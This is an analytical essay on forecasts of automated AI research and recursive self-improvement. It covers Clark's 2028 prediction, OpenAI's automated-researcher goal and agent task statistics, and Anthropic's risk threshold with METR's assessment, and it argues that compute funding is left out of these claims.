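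Favaro and Clark also expect that, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress will depend entirely on the supply of compute or on how fast AI finds ways to use it better. Finding better ways to use compute is the software loop, while increasing the supply requires funding. They accept that a sudden shortage of compute or electricity could slow progress, though they think a stall is unlikely. Their examples don't include a withdrawal by investors, which could have much the same effect. They also write that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, so the pace would also depend on developers' decisions.

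### Clark's forecast for 2028

In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter from May 2026, Clark gives a better than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading model will be able to train its successor with no human involved, and a 30% chance for 2027. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". The first prediction only requires a model to have the ability, while the second also requires someone to give it the chips. Clark doesn't suggest that the model would raise the money for them, so "completely autonomously" presumably refers to the research.

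Clark states some of his assumptions about resources. He expects models to become creative enough to replace researchers, provided scaling trends continue. He expects the first demonstration on a smaller model, partly because leading models cost so much more to train. One reason he gives for expecting progress is that hundreds of billions of dollars are going into organisations that want to automate AI research.

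But the only explanation he gives for a possible miss is a "fundamental deficiency" in current technology that people would have to fix with new ideas. A collapse in funding in 2027 could also cause a miss, even if nothing were wrong with the technology.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's aim of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it has already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

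OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. At present, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI could therefore achieve its aim while it still has a human finance chief and board and is making large losses.

Money still affects whether the self-improvement loop succeeds. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025. With fewer chips, the same people and agents would presumably have run fewer experiments.

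In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure covers only delegated tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so it leaves out the work researchers kept for themselves and does not measure AI's share of all research. Results also varied by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code.

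Spending on agents grew quickly over the same period. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the November report, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. Some of the improvement could therefore come from letting agents work longer or try more often. OpenAI could test this by giving the March and October agents the same budget for the same tasks.

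| Claim | Tasks covered | Compute | Who pays | Period | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark: compute sets the pace after full automation | All work on a successor | "Enough" to get there, then the limit on speed | Not stated | None given | AI does all the research, but human review still sets the pace |
| Clark: better than 60% chance of a self-trained successor | All the research and training | Scaling trends continue | Mostly investors, by implication | By the end of 2028 | No such model by then, although compute kept growing |
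| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | Research under human supervision | A limiting factor; no amount given | OpenAI, whose investors cover its losses | By March 2028 | Agents still can't go beyond well-defined tasks |
| OpenAI: 46% of tasks completed unaided | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | Whatever the agents used | OpenAI, whose investors cover its losses | October 2026 | A recheck finds that agents completed fewer, or needed help |

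A single miss would not refute Clark's forecast, because even a well-judged 60% forecast fails four times in ten.

### Risk thresholds and bought compute

AI companies publish risk frameworks that commit them to precautions when their models reach certain thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. If Tarn doubled its pace only by buying chips, it would not cross the threshold, because automated research would not be a plausible cause.

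Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. She bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by colleagues that she did not work on. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the study team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

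METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI speeds up a company's researchers, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half.

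Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles Tarn's research labour, counting people and agents together. Software progress then becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Tarn's lenders also pay for twice the research compute it would otherwise have, which multiplies the speed by another 1.37, making progress exactly twice as fast as it was originally. If Anthropic's threshold applied to Tarn's software progress, Tarn would reach the required pace only with the lenders' money, even though its AI would be equally capable without it.

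It is debatable whether Tarn would also meet the condition about the cause. Labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which may be enough to make AI a plausible cause. Tarn may also have bought the chips only because AI made them worth buying, in which case the whole doubling could be attributed to AI. But working out what would happen if the lenders left requires counting the chips separately.

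Cotra assumes that compute is growing no faster than before. For overall progress to double, algorithms then have to improve about two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes to progress and isn't speeding up. Her simple formula gives research labour and experimental compute equal weight, so this takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times for today, since faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. But if Anthropic had tripled its experimental compute relative to its earlier trend, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement would have taken only three times the labour instead of nine. METR's result therefore implies a much less powerful AI if Anthropic also expanded its research budget faster than before.

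Whether Anthropic crosses its own threshold could depend on the budget. In August, the company said in the public version of its risk report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

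OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, which include thresholds for automated research. Whether a company could reach one of these thresholds by buying compute depends on what the threshold measures.

| What the threshold measures | If Tarn doubles its pace only by buying compute |
|---|---|
| An ability, such as doing a researcher's whole job | Not crossed, unless the extra compute produces a model with that ability |
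| The pace of progress, whatever the cause | Crossed |
| The pace of progress due to AI, as at Anthropic | Not crossed |

In its September report, OpenAI also promises more broadly to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This promise could apply to a speed-up from any cause, but only if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes separate reporting of how much of the research AI does and how the company allocates compute. An outsider could then see whether the two had risen together, but would still need the company's accounts to find out who paid.

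### Two claims with the funding written in

Clark's forecast could read as follows:

> If compute at the leading AI companies keeps growing at about its recent rate, there is a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 one of their models will be able to train its successor without human researchers, using chips the company supplies.

This version gives no probability for the case where investment falls and compute slows, and a miss in that case would be weak evidence about whether the technology is deficient. A forecast for that case needs a separate probability. Perhaps Clark's 60% already allows for a slump. For example, if a slump has a 20% chance and would cut the chance of success to 30%, the chance with continued funding has to be 67.5% to give 60% overall. These numbers are invented, but forecasters could easily publish their own. A slump would also affect some of Clark's milestones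 more than others. A small model that trains its successor might still appear on time, because it needs little money, but a leading model that does the same would probably be late.

The condition refers to compute because compute growth could slow even if investors remained generous. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they use a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

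OpenAI's aim could read:

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. Reaching that goal depends on investors covering the company's losses until then and on its research compute continuing to grow.

Without new investment, the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 could last until the March 2028 deadline if losses stayed at the third quarter's rate. At twice that rate, the money would run out in less than a year and a half.

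To stop its losses from growing, OpenAI might have to hold its research compute roughly flat. A claim rewritten on that assumption would no longer give March 2028 as the date for an automated researcher. The agents would keep working, but OpenAI would depend more on better algorithms to reach its goal.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute for Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that OpenAI has plenty of other uses for research compute, so a smaller budget would probably mean giving up useful experiments.

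### Revenue, finance chiefs and distant consequences

AI companies' total revenue growth can speed up even if AI has not begun to improve itself. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. Todd considers revenue alongside trends in capabilities and points to a simpler cause than automated research. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

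Two companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if neither company's own growth rate rises. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The extra income may pay for more research, but you can't tell from the growth figures whether people or AI do that research.

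The opposite mistake is to treat a human finance chief as proof that research isn't automated. According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief spends 30% to 40% of the working week on compute strategy. Buying compute falls outside most published definitions of AI research, so an AI system could do all of Anthropic's research while a person still bought the chips. But several definitions include dividing compute among research teams, so a sceptic would have a better argument if the finance chief chose which experiments got the chips, instead of only setting the total.

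Another mistake is to define the milestone narrowly and then attribute to it consequences that require much more. Clark's definition requires only that a model be able to train its successor, and people can still provide the money, chips and customers. Yet he expects a huge rise in productivity wherever people use AI, and a "machine economy" of companies with many computers and few workers. AI might eventually run some companies by itself. All these companies would need their own compute, finance and customers.

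Clark recognises some of the obstacles, as he expects demand for AI to exceed the supply of compute and slow processes such as drug trials to hold back the economy. But his 60% applies only to the milestone. If the money and customers for a machine economy then had an even chance of following within a few years, the chance of reaching the milestone and getting the money and customers would be 30%. Favaro and Clark are more careful in their June essay, where they write that self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change industrial production or markets.
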